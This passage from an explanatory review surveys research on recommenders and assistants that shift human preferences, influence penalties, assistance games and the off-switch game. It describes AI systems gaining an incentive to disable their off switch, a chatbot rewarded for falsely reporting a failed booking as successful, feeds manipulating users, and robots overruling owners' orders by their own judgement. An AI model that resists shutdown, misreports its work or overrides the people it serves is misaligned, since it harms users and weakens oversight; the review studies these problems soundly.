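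This choice also affects many people at once. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues gave every assistant some values chosen by its developer. These values pulled all users in the same direction and made communities less distinct, even when users had little influence on one another. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a settled theory of changing preferences. But a friend who urges Diana to exercise knows her, can hear her reasons for staying on the couch, and isn't urging millions of other people to do the same.

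## Objectives designed to prevent or limit influence

Designers who can't decide which of Diana's preferences should count could still try to build a trainer that gains nothing by changing them. In several proposals, the system still maximises an objective, but designers remove the reward for influencing people or limit how much influence the system may have. Nearly all of these proposals compare how a person develops with the system to how she would have developed without it, so they require a way to work out what would have happened without it.

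### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that a company should predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. Their method learns from records of past use:

1. A neural network reads the lists of items a user has seen and what she picked from each.
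2. It produces a guess about her present preferences, in the form of probabilities.
3. An assumed model of choice, similar to the Boltzmann formula, turns this guess into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list.
4. Training compares the prediction with her actual pick and adjusts the network.

To forecast the effect of a new feed, the company has the feed produce a list, simulates the user's pick, adds both to her history and repeats the process. The company also needs a baseline for how her preferences would have changed anyway. The ideal baseline is how they would develop if she could see and digest all the available content. Nobody can observe such a user, so Carroll and colleagues instead use a feed that shows random items, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

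The new objective scores each item three times:

r(xₜ, uₜ) + ν₁ r(xₜ, u₀) + ν₂ r(xₜ, nₜ).

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, and r is the engagement it brings under a given set of preferences. The user's preferences are uₜ at step t and u₀ at the start, and nₜ is what they would have been with a random feed. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much u₀ and nₜ count.

The penalty lowers the score for influencing the user but doesn't rule influence out. In the tractor example, a hundred tractor videos bring 13.2 clicks and a hundred varied items bring 10. Suppose a random feed would not have made the user a fan, so that with either her initial or her natural preferences she would have clicked on only 6 of the tractor videos. With equal weights, the tractor videos score 13.2 + 6 + 6 = 25.2 and the varied items score 30, so the feed doesn't change her tastes. But if fans clicked on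 20% of tractor videos instead of 15%, each tractor video shown once she was a fan would score 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.32, against 0.30 for a varied item, and over a long enough horizon the feed would make her a fan.

Carroll and colleagues tested the objective on simulated users whose choices were more predictable in two regions of preference space. A feed could therefore gain by moving users there, and the feed with a long horizon drove them towards one of these regions. The table shows the engagement for three feeds, as judged by each set of preferences.

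| Preferences used to judge | One-step feed, no penalty | Long-horizon feed, no penalty | Long-horizon feed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-horizon feed's ordinary engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues consider this a slight loss, but it might not be slight for a company that depends on advertising. The improvement in the last two rows is partly automatic, because training rewarded the penalised feed for exactly these measures. But the users' preferences also stayed closer to their initial and natural ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon feed would act on its incentive, and that real users probably change in more complicated ways.

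### Leaving changes in the person out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose not counting any reward that reaches the score by way of changes in the person. Designers first mark some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a good reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. A person's political beliefs might be an example. When training evaluates an action a, it uses

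U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a),

where Z_a is how the delicate parts would develop after that action and Z_ā is how they would develop after some default action ā. In the causal diagram of a feed, this cuts the arrow from posts to opinions, so the feed no longer has an instrumental control incentive over opinions.

A toy example of a path-specific objective involves an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a man is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary optimiser pushes him into the river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, training scores the short path as if he were still standing there, so pushing him gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If he ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, and the objective gives it no reason to pull him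 out.

A feed trained this way would score the tractor videos as if the user never became a fan. A hundred of them would score 6 clicks, compared with 10 for varied items, no matter how often a fan would click. But the feed would still show the partisan items from the earlier example, because they get more clicks than varied items even before they change the user, and she would still become a partisan. The objective removes the incentive to change her but doesn't prevent harm that occurs as a side effect.

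Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. They tested the method on the toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

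In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues say this kind of method hides an incentive rather than removing it. An outer loop that kept whichever feed got the most real clicks could therefore reveal the incentive again.

Designers must also decide what to protect from influence. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the service, assuming that a service may fairly build loyalty by being good. The research on sycophantic chatbots suggests that loyalty can also come from flattery. However, protecting loyalty can backfire. In the earlier clickbait example, the user clicks on the first clickbait item 15% of the time, compared with 10% for an ordinary item, but she then loses trust and her click rate falls to 6%. An objective that ignores changes in her trust counts ten clickbait items as 1.5 clicks and ten ordinary ones as 1. The clickbait would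 actually get 0.15 + 9 × 0.06 = 0.69 clicks, but the feed would still choose it because the objective doesn't penalise the loss of trust.

### Keeping preferences on their natural course

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes the general form of such objectives. They judge each step by the preferences the person would probably have had if the system had done nothing:

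Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Unlike initial reward, this objective lets the standard change as the person would have changed without the system, but it doesn't prevent influence. Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so this objective commits him to life as a poet, just as initial reward does.

The paper therefore also considers an outright ban. The system maximises real-time reward, but may use only policies for which

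P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).

This also rules out accidental influence. Suppose the feed with the partisan items also has cartoons, which get clicks 11% of the time and leave users exactly as varied items would. The partisan items would get more clicks, but they change the user, so the feed has to show the cartoons.

The ban also excludes beneficial influence. A preference state includes beliefs, so a maths tutor could not teach anything. If, without the system, a man has a 30% chance of becoming addicted to betting, the system must leave that chance unchanged, and an assistant that taught him the true odds would break the rule. In most of the paper's examples, the best permitted policy is to do nothing.

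### Influence that every preference state approves

The paper's other proposal allows influence if every preference state the person could reach would accept it. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from preference state θ. Among these policies, the system must choose one that nobody could improve for one preference state without making it worse for another. Economists call this Pareto efficiency, and the paper calls the objective ParetoUD.

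In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. Suppose that undecided Taylor values each career at 5, Taylor the cook values cooking at 10 and teaching at 3, and Taylor the teacher values teaching at 10 and cooking at 3. All three value staying stuck at 0, so they prefer either career to inaction, and ParetoUD therefore permits persuasion in both directions. It doesn't need to assume that a 10 means the same to the cook as to the teacher. But it leaves a decision as important as Taylor's career to an arbitrary tie-break.

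Agreement of this kind is rare. Natural Bob scores being shown a conspiracy video at −100, compared with 10 otherwise, so any policy that shows him even one fails. Influenced Bob would object to being left alone, but his objection has no effect because being left alone is the baseline. Diana has the same scores as Bob, so her trainer may never nudge her.

The rule also excludes actions because of preference states that the system could produce but never would. Suppose that a tutor who pushed a pupil too hard could make her so resentful that she would rate any lesson as worse than none. Because the tutor could cause this resentment, the rule would exclude even gentle lessons, which would never cause it. A more capable system can produce more kinds of preference state, so the rule may exclude more of its actions.

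Even unanimous approval doesn't guarantee acceptable methods. In another example from the paper, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him aim for three by raising his anxiety about dehydration. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but he is now anxious and rates his situation at −5, whereas with his original preferences he would have rated it at 0. ParetoUD selects this policy, although most people would expect a helpful assistant to find a kinder one.

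### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it implausible that AI systems could avoid influencing preferences, and propose limiting the amount. They measure influence at time t by the distance d between the person's expected preference state under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

A policy is admissible only if it stays within a total budget B and under a cap δ_max at every step:

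Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for all t.

Suppose that a number between 0 and 1 measures how much a pupil likes poetry, and that without a reading app it would have stayed at 0.2. The budget is 2 and the cap is 0.3. If the app raises the number to 0.4, each step uses 0.2 units of the budget, which runs out after ten steps. Over a hundred steps, the budget would allow a constant change of only 0.02. The budget therefore restricts lasting changes most, which is sensible for addiction but not for education.

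Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences can be from the baseline. The app could move the pupil from 0.2 to 0.5 in a single step but could never move her to 0.55, even slowly. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each step with the previous one. It also compares only averages. If a feed were equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or the far right, her expected position would still be in the middle, so the formula would measure no change. Comparing all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as the outright ban does, would fix this.

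An advantage of the budget is that it can use a baseline other than inaction. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor, so that ordinary teaching would use up little or none of the budget. Because the budget alone doesn't distinguish learning from getting hooked, they add other constraints, for instance that the person's factual errors should not be expected to grow. But their proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves others to choose the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance.

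### What counts as doing nothing

The simplest baseline is the person as she was at the start. Carroll and colleagues reject it in their paper on manipulation because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news feed keeps its readers informed. Using a random feed as the baseline allows for change, but it is an odd substitute for having no feed. Random recommendations also moved users' preferences in the 2022 simulation, in the opposite direction from the trained feeds, and real people without a recommender would search or ask their friends. Silence is the obvious form of inaction for a chatbot, but someone who gets no answer will usually ask elsewhere.

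The baseline is also hard to choose for a system already in use. Suppose that a feed has made a user a partisan over five years. The company could compare her with how she would develop if the feed stopped today, but then her partisanship is part of the baseline and the objective penalises the feed for changing her back. The experiment on X suggests that this is a real concern, because switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the opinions of people who had been using it. The company could instead compare her with how she would be if she had never used the feed, but it would have to estimate those preferences without being able to observe them.

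Even a perfectly measured baseline may be a bad one. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing a system against no intervention is not enough when existing preferences already reflect harm, such as addiction, discrimination or violence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* recommends particular caution about influence wherever inaction is hard to define. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give designers a baseline to put into the objective.

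### Measuring preferences that nobody can observe

A company can check whether its model predicts clicks, but not whether the preferences it infers from them are correct. When Carroll and colleagues deliberately gave their method a somewhat wrong model of choice, it still estimated preferences nearly as well as a benchmark with an exact model of how users changed. Its errors in predicting clicks were also a good guide to how wrong the model of choice was. However, real users sometimes ignore things they like to steer an algorithm, and a model that treated this as a lack of interest would infer a change of taste that hadn't happened.

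In their simulation, the three engagement measures for a feed without the penalty summed to 3.36, but the learned model estimated the sum at 7.17. Although the model still ranked this feed below the penalised one, its estimate made the feed look much less harmful than it was.

A penalty based on estimated influence is itself a proxy objective, so an optimiser may find kinds of influence that the estimate misses. This happened when researchers filtered chatbots' training data and the chatbots learned the harms that the filter didn't catch. The feed simulation showed no sign of this, as the penalised feed's true score of 15.52 was slightly above the estimate of 15.15. But that feed could choose among only six kinds of list, so it had little opportunity to find influence that the estimate missed.

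To score the twenty-first tractor video under the path-specific objective, designers must know how the user would respond to the video if the first twenty had not affected her tastes. That response is even harder to observe. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't in general reveal such effects beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

### Losing beneficial influence

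For some systems, these objectives could reward the wrong kind of help. Suppose developers train a therapy chatbot on how patients say they feel, and mark patients' beliefs as delicate so that it won't manipulate them. If the chatbot helps a patient drop a false belief that she is worthless, the objective doesn't count her improved mood, because it came from a change in her beliefs. It does count the pleasure she gets from a soothing conversation that doesn't change the belief. Removing an incentive to manipulate patients would therefore strengthen the incentive to flatter them.

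A therapy chatbot's objective could exempt the beliefs that therapy is supposed to change, but the chatbot would then have an incentive to control exactly those beliefs, and someone would have to decide which changes count as recovery. Kanwal and Tran suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence. A weather app would avoid the strict ones, but they would apply to tutors and therapy chatbots, which are among the most influential systems and which people use because they want to change.

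## The case for machines that are uncertain about human objectives

A feed with a penalty for influence still maximises an objective that its designers wrote down in advance, and it does so whether or not they got it right. Russell proposes building machines that don't take any stated objective as final. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles from *Human Compatible*:

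1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it doesn't know what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from what people do.

The first principle gives the machine no interests of its own. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell contrasts this principle with science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the third of which tells a robot to protect its own existence. Russell considers that law unnecessary because, if people need the machine, the first principle already gives it a reason to stay in working order.

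### Asking, waiting and accepting correction

A machine is uncertain about preferences, in Russell's sense, if it gives a probability to each of several things that people might want. Suppose the software that runs the town's budget knows that residents value roads and parks. It gives a 50% chance to their valuing clinics and schools just as much, and a 50% chance to their not valuing them at all. It then maximises

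ln x₁ + ln x₂ + 0.5 (ln x₃ + ln x₄),

and the best split of the twelve units is four each for roads and parks and two each for clinics and schools. If residents want all four goods, this gives them a utility of 4.16, not far below the best possible 4.39. When the software was certain that only roads and parks mattered, it took almost everything from the other two.

So far, though, the software acts just like a machine whose fixed objective is the average of the two possibilities. Russell says such an average can always replace uncertainty about the objective if the machine can't learn more about it. He finds it puzzling that AI researchers accepted uncertainty about the state of the world in the 1980s but mostly kept treating the objective as certain, even for problems like recommending medical treatment, where nobody knows the patient's preferences at the start.

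Optimising for the average of the possible objectives is no longer enough once the machine can get more evidence. If the software asks the residents which goods matter, it can give roads and parks six units each if only those matter, for a utility of 3.58, or three units to each of the four goods if all matter, for 4.39. The expected utility before it hears the answer is 3.99. Without asking, it would give four units each to roads and parks and two to each of the other goods, for a utility of 2.77 in the first case and 4.16 in the second, which averages 3.47. Asking therefore raises expected utility by 0.52, and the software should ask whenever the question itself would reduce the residents' utility by less than that.

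By the same calculation, the software should wait for next week's vote, which will settle the matter, if the loss from the delay is less than 0.52. And if residents protest when it starts to close a clinic, the protest is evidence that they value clinics, so the software moves resources back. Nobody has to program rules for asking, waiting or accepting correction, because all three help the software satisfy preferences it doesn't fully know. A protest gives software with a fixed objective no information about what to aim for.

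The benefit depends on the probability the software assigns to clinics mattering. If that probability were 1% and nobody corrected the software, it would leave clinics and schools with about 0.06 units each. Utility would then be about −2.1 if residents wanted all four goods.

### Assistance games

The standard formal model of this idea comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, who share one reward function. In full, the game consists of

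⟨S, A^H, A^R, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩.

S and T are the states and the rule for how they change, as in a Markov decision process, and A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and the robot. Θ is the set of things the human might want. At the start, chance picks one of them, θ, according to the probabilities P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. The players then choose their strategies to maximise

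E[R(s₁, a₁^H, a₁^R; θ) + γ R(s₂, a₂^H, a₂^R; θ) + γ² R(s₃, a₃^H, a₃^R; θ) + …],

where γ gives later rewards a smaller weight. In the model of changing preferences, θ could change from one step to the next. Here it stays the same throughout the game, so the robot can learn it but not alter it.

After each human action, the robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a^H) ∝ P(a^H | θ) P(θ).

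An action is evidence for an objective θ to the extent that a person who wanted θ would have been likely to take it. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, also infers a reward function from behaviour, but it treats the person as acting alone, whereas in an assistance game she knows that the robot is watching. A cook might hold up a packet of nuts and shake her head to tell the robot about her allergy, even though this does nothing to prepare the dinner. Because both players receive the same reward, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so neither activity needs a separate reward.

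The shared reward also differs from the reward in ordinary chatbot training. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained got a good rating for claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the user has her ticket, so a chatbot would gain nothing by lying. But the robot doesn't observe this reward while it is helping someone, so its designers have to train it on cases where they know θ, or have it plan using its own probabilities.

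### A stated objective as evidence

People will keep giving machines explicit objectives, and Russell's approach doesn't require a machine to ignore them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated reward function as further evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that she chose the function because it led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. The machine then works out which true objectives would have made that choice sensible.

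*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) illustrates the problem using the example of a self-driving car whose designers wrote its reward function for clear weather. Suppose the function doesn't mention ice. On dry roads, the car would drive the same way whether or not its reward penalised speeding on ice, so the omission isn't evidence that the designers don't care about ice. When the car first meets an icy road, it should consider both rewards possible and slow down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of cautious planning in new settings, and their experiments suggest that it can reduce harmful side effects.

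A feed could treat its click objective in the same way. Its designers probably chose clicks because, among the items they had in mind, people clicked on what they were glad to see. Their choice is good evidence about ordinary news and videos, but very little evidence about a series of videos that would hook the user, if nobody had such a series in mind. The feed would then have a reason to check with the user before showing it.

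### The incentive to leave the off switch alone

A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Nate Soares and colleagues looked for ways to alter a machine's objective so that it would allow a shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) later showed that uncertainty about the objective can give a machine a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

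In their game, a robot is considering an action that would give the human a utility of U. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. This is worth E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off. If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of utility U, deferring is worth E[π(U) U].

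The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of the two differences, so

Δ = min{E[−U (1 − π(U))], E[U π(U)]}.

The first term compares deferring with acting at once and depends only on the cases where she stops the action. The second compares deferring with switching off and depends only on the cases where she allows the action.

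Now suppose that the human is rational, so that she allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. The formula becomes

Δ = min{E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0), E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0)}.

Neither term can be negative, so the robot never loses by deferring. If it gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad, both terms are positive and deferring is strictly best. This result, the paper's Theorem 1, holds even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good. She stops the action only if it would be bad for her, and the robot's only aim is to do what is good for her.

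The result depends on both the robot's uncertainty about U and the connection between U and the human's decision. If the robot is certain that U is positive, deferring is no better than acting at once, and any chance that she might stop a good action by mistake gives the robot a reason to disable the switch. If her decision had nothing to do with U and she let the robot act with probability p, deferring would be worth p E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Human error and misheard answers weaken the connection between her decision and U, so they reduce the robot's incentive to defer.

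The theorem is close to an older result about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose that someone who maximises expected utility can get free evidence before choosing among some options f. If E stands for what she might learn, then

Σ P(E) max_f E[f | E] ≥ max_f E[f],

where the sum runs over everything she might learn. After seeing the evidence she can still choose what she would have chosen without it, and sometimes the evidence points her to something better. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the evidence, and it tells the robot whether U is positive or negative.

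### Rob, Alice and the hotel

Russell illustrates the theorem with Rob, a software assistant that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob believes that her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, and doing nothing is worth 0. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case her utility is 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids the 40% of cases in which the booking would have given her an average utility of −20.

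In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) also works out the case where Rob is more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. The table adds a third case in which Rob is almost sure.

| Range of Alice's utility | Book at once | Chance that she approves | Average utility if she approves | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 60% | 30 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 90% | 45 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
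| −1 to 99 | 49 | 99% | 49.5 | 49.005 | 0.005 |

The gain is always positive, as the theorem requires, but it shrinks quickly as Rob becomes more confident. If the range is 100 wide and its lowest value is −L, the gain is L²/200 (for L up to 50), so making the worst case ten times milder makes the gain a hundred times smaller. The size of the gain matters because each question interrupts Alice. If an interruption lowers her payoff by 1 unit, Rob should ask her in the first case and book without asking in the other two. An assistant that has studied Alice for years will often be in the third case, where even a trivial inconvenience outweighs the gain from asking.

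Designers can't avoid this by making Rob less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. More uncertainty than that strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### From ten goals to 10^400

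For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small worlds, because the robot has to plan for every belief it might form about the human's goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor, but later experiments still used around ten possible goals or fewer.

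In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a much larger game. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, the block-building video game, while an assistant tries to help. The person can see a blueprint, but the assistant can see only her actions. There are more than 10^400 possible goals. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

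The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It easily built houses when it knew the goal, but it was almost no help when the goal was hidden. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. Even with several improvements, it built only about 7% of the house. One improvement rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by keeping the person from building. A small change to the shared reward can therefore bring back the kind of incentive that the game is supposed to remove.

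The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The algorithm then simulates possible sequences of moves, much as chess and Go programs do, and chooses an action that does well on average across those predictions. With a simulated human partner, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the partner's building actions from 200 to 158.

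The researchers also trained assistants in two ways that resemble the early stages of chatbot training. One learned to predict human building moves, and another was then tuned to imitate an expert human helper. Neither built more than 3% of the house. In a trial with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order.

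| Helper | Average helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It had inferred from the person's behaviour that the extra blocks were unwanted, as Russell's third principle requires.

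This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but a person's preference for a particular Minecraft house is fairly easy to learn. She knows exactly what she wants, the blueprint never changes, and a computer can score every block. The researchers also didn't compare their assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that method doesn't fit the game easily. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an assistance game would beat the training leading chatbots receive.

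### Algorithms with proved guarantees

AssistanceZero was published without a proof of how close it gets to the best possible assistance. Two papers from July 2026 give such proofs for simpler games.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. In each round the human sees what she currently wants and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They have to develop a shared code while also getting things done, which is difficult. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are already 10^20 pairs of strategies.

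The paper's algorithms avoid searching through every pair of strategies. Over T rounds, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly like T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only like the square root of T. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless a widely believed conjecture about computational difficulty is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better in a typical one.

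However, the guarantee assumes that the human follows an algorithm too, and that the assistant learns the true reward after every round. If that reward were a user's rating, the assistant could again gain by misleading her. Her preferences may differ from round to round, but their sequence must be fixed before the game begins, so the assistant can't influence it.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that whether anyone can correct a robot can depend on how the robot interprets behaviour. In the paper's example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two more to place. The human wants both at the side of the stack. The robot thinks she probably wants one at the side and one on top. She moves next and places a block at the side.

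Suppose the robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. Someone who wanted both blocks at the side would certainly have made this move, while someone who wanted one of each would have made it half the time. If the robot gave her true goal a probability of b beforehand, it now gives it

2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, this is only one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, and the shape would still have been wrong. Whenever b is below one third, nothing she can do will get her the shape she wants.

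A robot reasons differently if it expects her to teach. If she had wanted one of each, she would have put her block on top, because that move rules out the other goal. She put it at the side, so the robot infers that she wants both there. The more reliably she chooses the best move, the closer the robot's probability for her true goal gets to 1, whatever b was. Teaching doesn't set her back, because the block at the side was a correct move anyway. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games where every goal has its own move that reveals it without setting her back, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategies, and a computer can find them quickly. They leave games in which one action fits several goals to future work, and these presumably include most everyday requests.

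### The distance from current language models

Developers don't train chatbots this way. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards single answers that people rate highly, which discourages a model from asking what the user meant. They sketch an alternative in which the messages are the actions in an assistance game and a description of the user's task serves as θ. One language model would play the user, and a second, given the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then earn no reward for fooling the user. But the judge's verdict would still be a proxy objective, which the assistant could learn to game.

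It is easier to add this kind of reasoning to a model that developers have already trained. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do this with a method called REVOIR:

1. The model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight.
2. It imagines how the user would answer a question in each case, and how much better it could then do the task.
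3. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than the trouble of answering.

This is the calculation from the hotel example, with a penalty for interrupting Alice. The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less often when users could easily correct a wrong answer. However, language models played all the users, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

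Better reasoning alone doesn't seem to make models ask for clarification. When the researchers gave ordinary reasoning models more time to think, the models generally asked for fewer clarifications and seemed to spend the time composing a better answer. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three vision-language models to ask for clarification when they were unsure. Even in simple tasks, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty and act on it.

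Training can improve the clarifying questions a model asks. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a single model to take into account a penalty for asking questions, which is given in its instructions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested a trained assistant with real people. The assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions than before training, and its results came closer to the target with less internal reasoning.

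Russell proposes more than a machine that asks good questions. In an assistance game, the machine has reason both to ask and to accept correction because it is uncertain about what the person wants. A model that asks because questions led to higher scores in training is still the product of a fixed objective, and it may stop asking, or resist correction, wherever that scores better. None of these experiments tested whether a language model would let someone switch it off because it was uncertain about what that person wanted.

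## Objections to relying on uncertainty

The off-switch theorem shows that an uncertain machine has a reason to let a person stop it, but it assumes an idealised situation. The person never makes a mistake and knows everything relevant that the machine knows. The machine always understands her decision, and what she wants is among the possibilities it considers from the start. Any of these assumptions can fail, and some critics doubt that there is a single thing she wants.

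### People who make mistakes

Suppose Rob, the software assistant, is certain that a hotel is worth 10 to Alice, and Alice turns down good bookings by mistake 5% of the time. Asking her is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average, while booking without asking is worth 10, so Rob should book without asking. If he isn't sure that she would like the hotel, asking lets her turn down a bad booking, but she might also turn down a good one by mistake. He should then ask only if his uncertainty is large enough to outweigh her error rate.

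Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse a version of the game in which the machine learns a person's utility from her choices. They prove that if she sometimes errs and the machine has no uncertainty, deferring is never its best option. If she errs and the machine is uncertain, deferring may or may not be best, depending on the game's parameters. They also ran 1,000 simulated games in which the machine learned from 30 error-prone choices. A machine that relied on a single best estimate of her utility, as a standard neural network does, never deferred. Machines that kept track of their uncertainty did better, even when they could only approximate it.

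One reply is that a good machine shouldn't always defer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving.

In one model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. After each order, the robot updates its estimate of what she wants, then either obeys or does something else. If she always gives the best order, the best robot always obeys. If she sometimes errs, the best robot serves her better than an obedient one would, but only by disobeying. As it learns, it ends up following only the orders that are best. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually benefits from being overruled, although her mistakes also slow the robot's learning.

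These benefits depend on the robot having the right model of what its owner might care about. Suppose a car can drive at 30, 50 or 70 miles an hour, and it models its owner's utility as a constant times the speed. If the constant is positive, 70 is best, and if it is negative, 30 is best. No constant makes 50 better than both. The owner orders 50 because she gets carsick at 70 and would be late at 30, but the model can't represent this preference, so the car treats her order as a mistake.

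Milli and colleagues simulated both kinds of error in the model. Robots whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still ended up with the full benefit of acting on their own judgement. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

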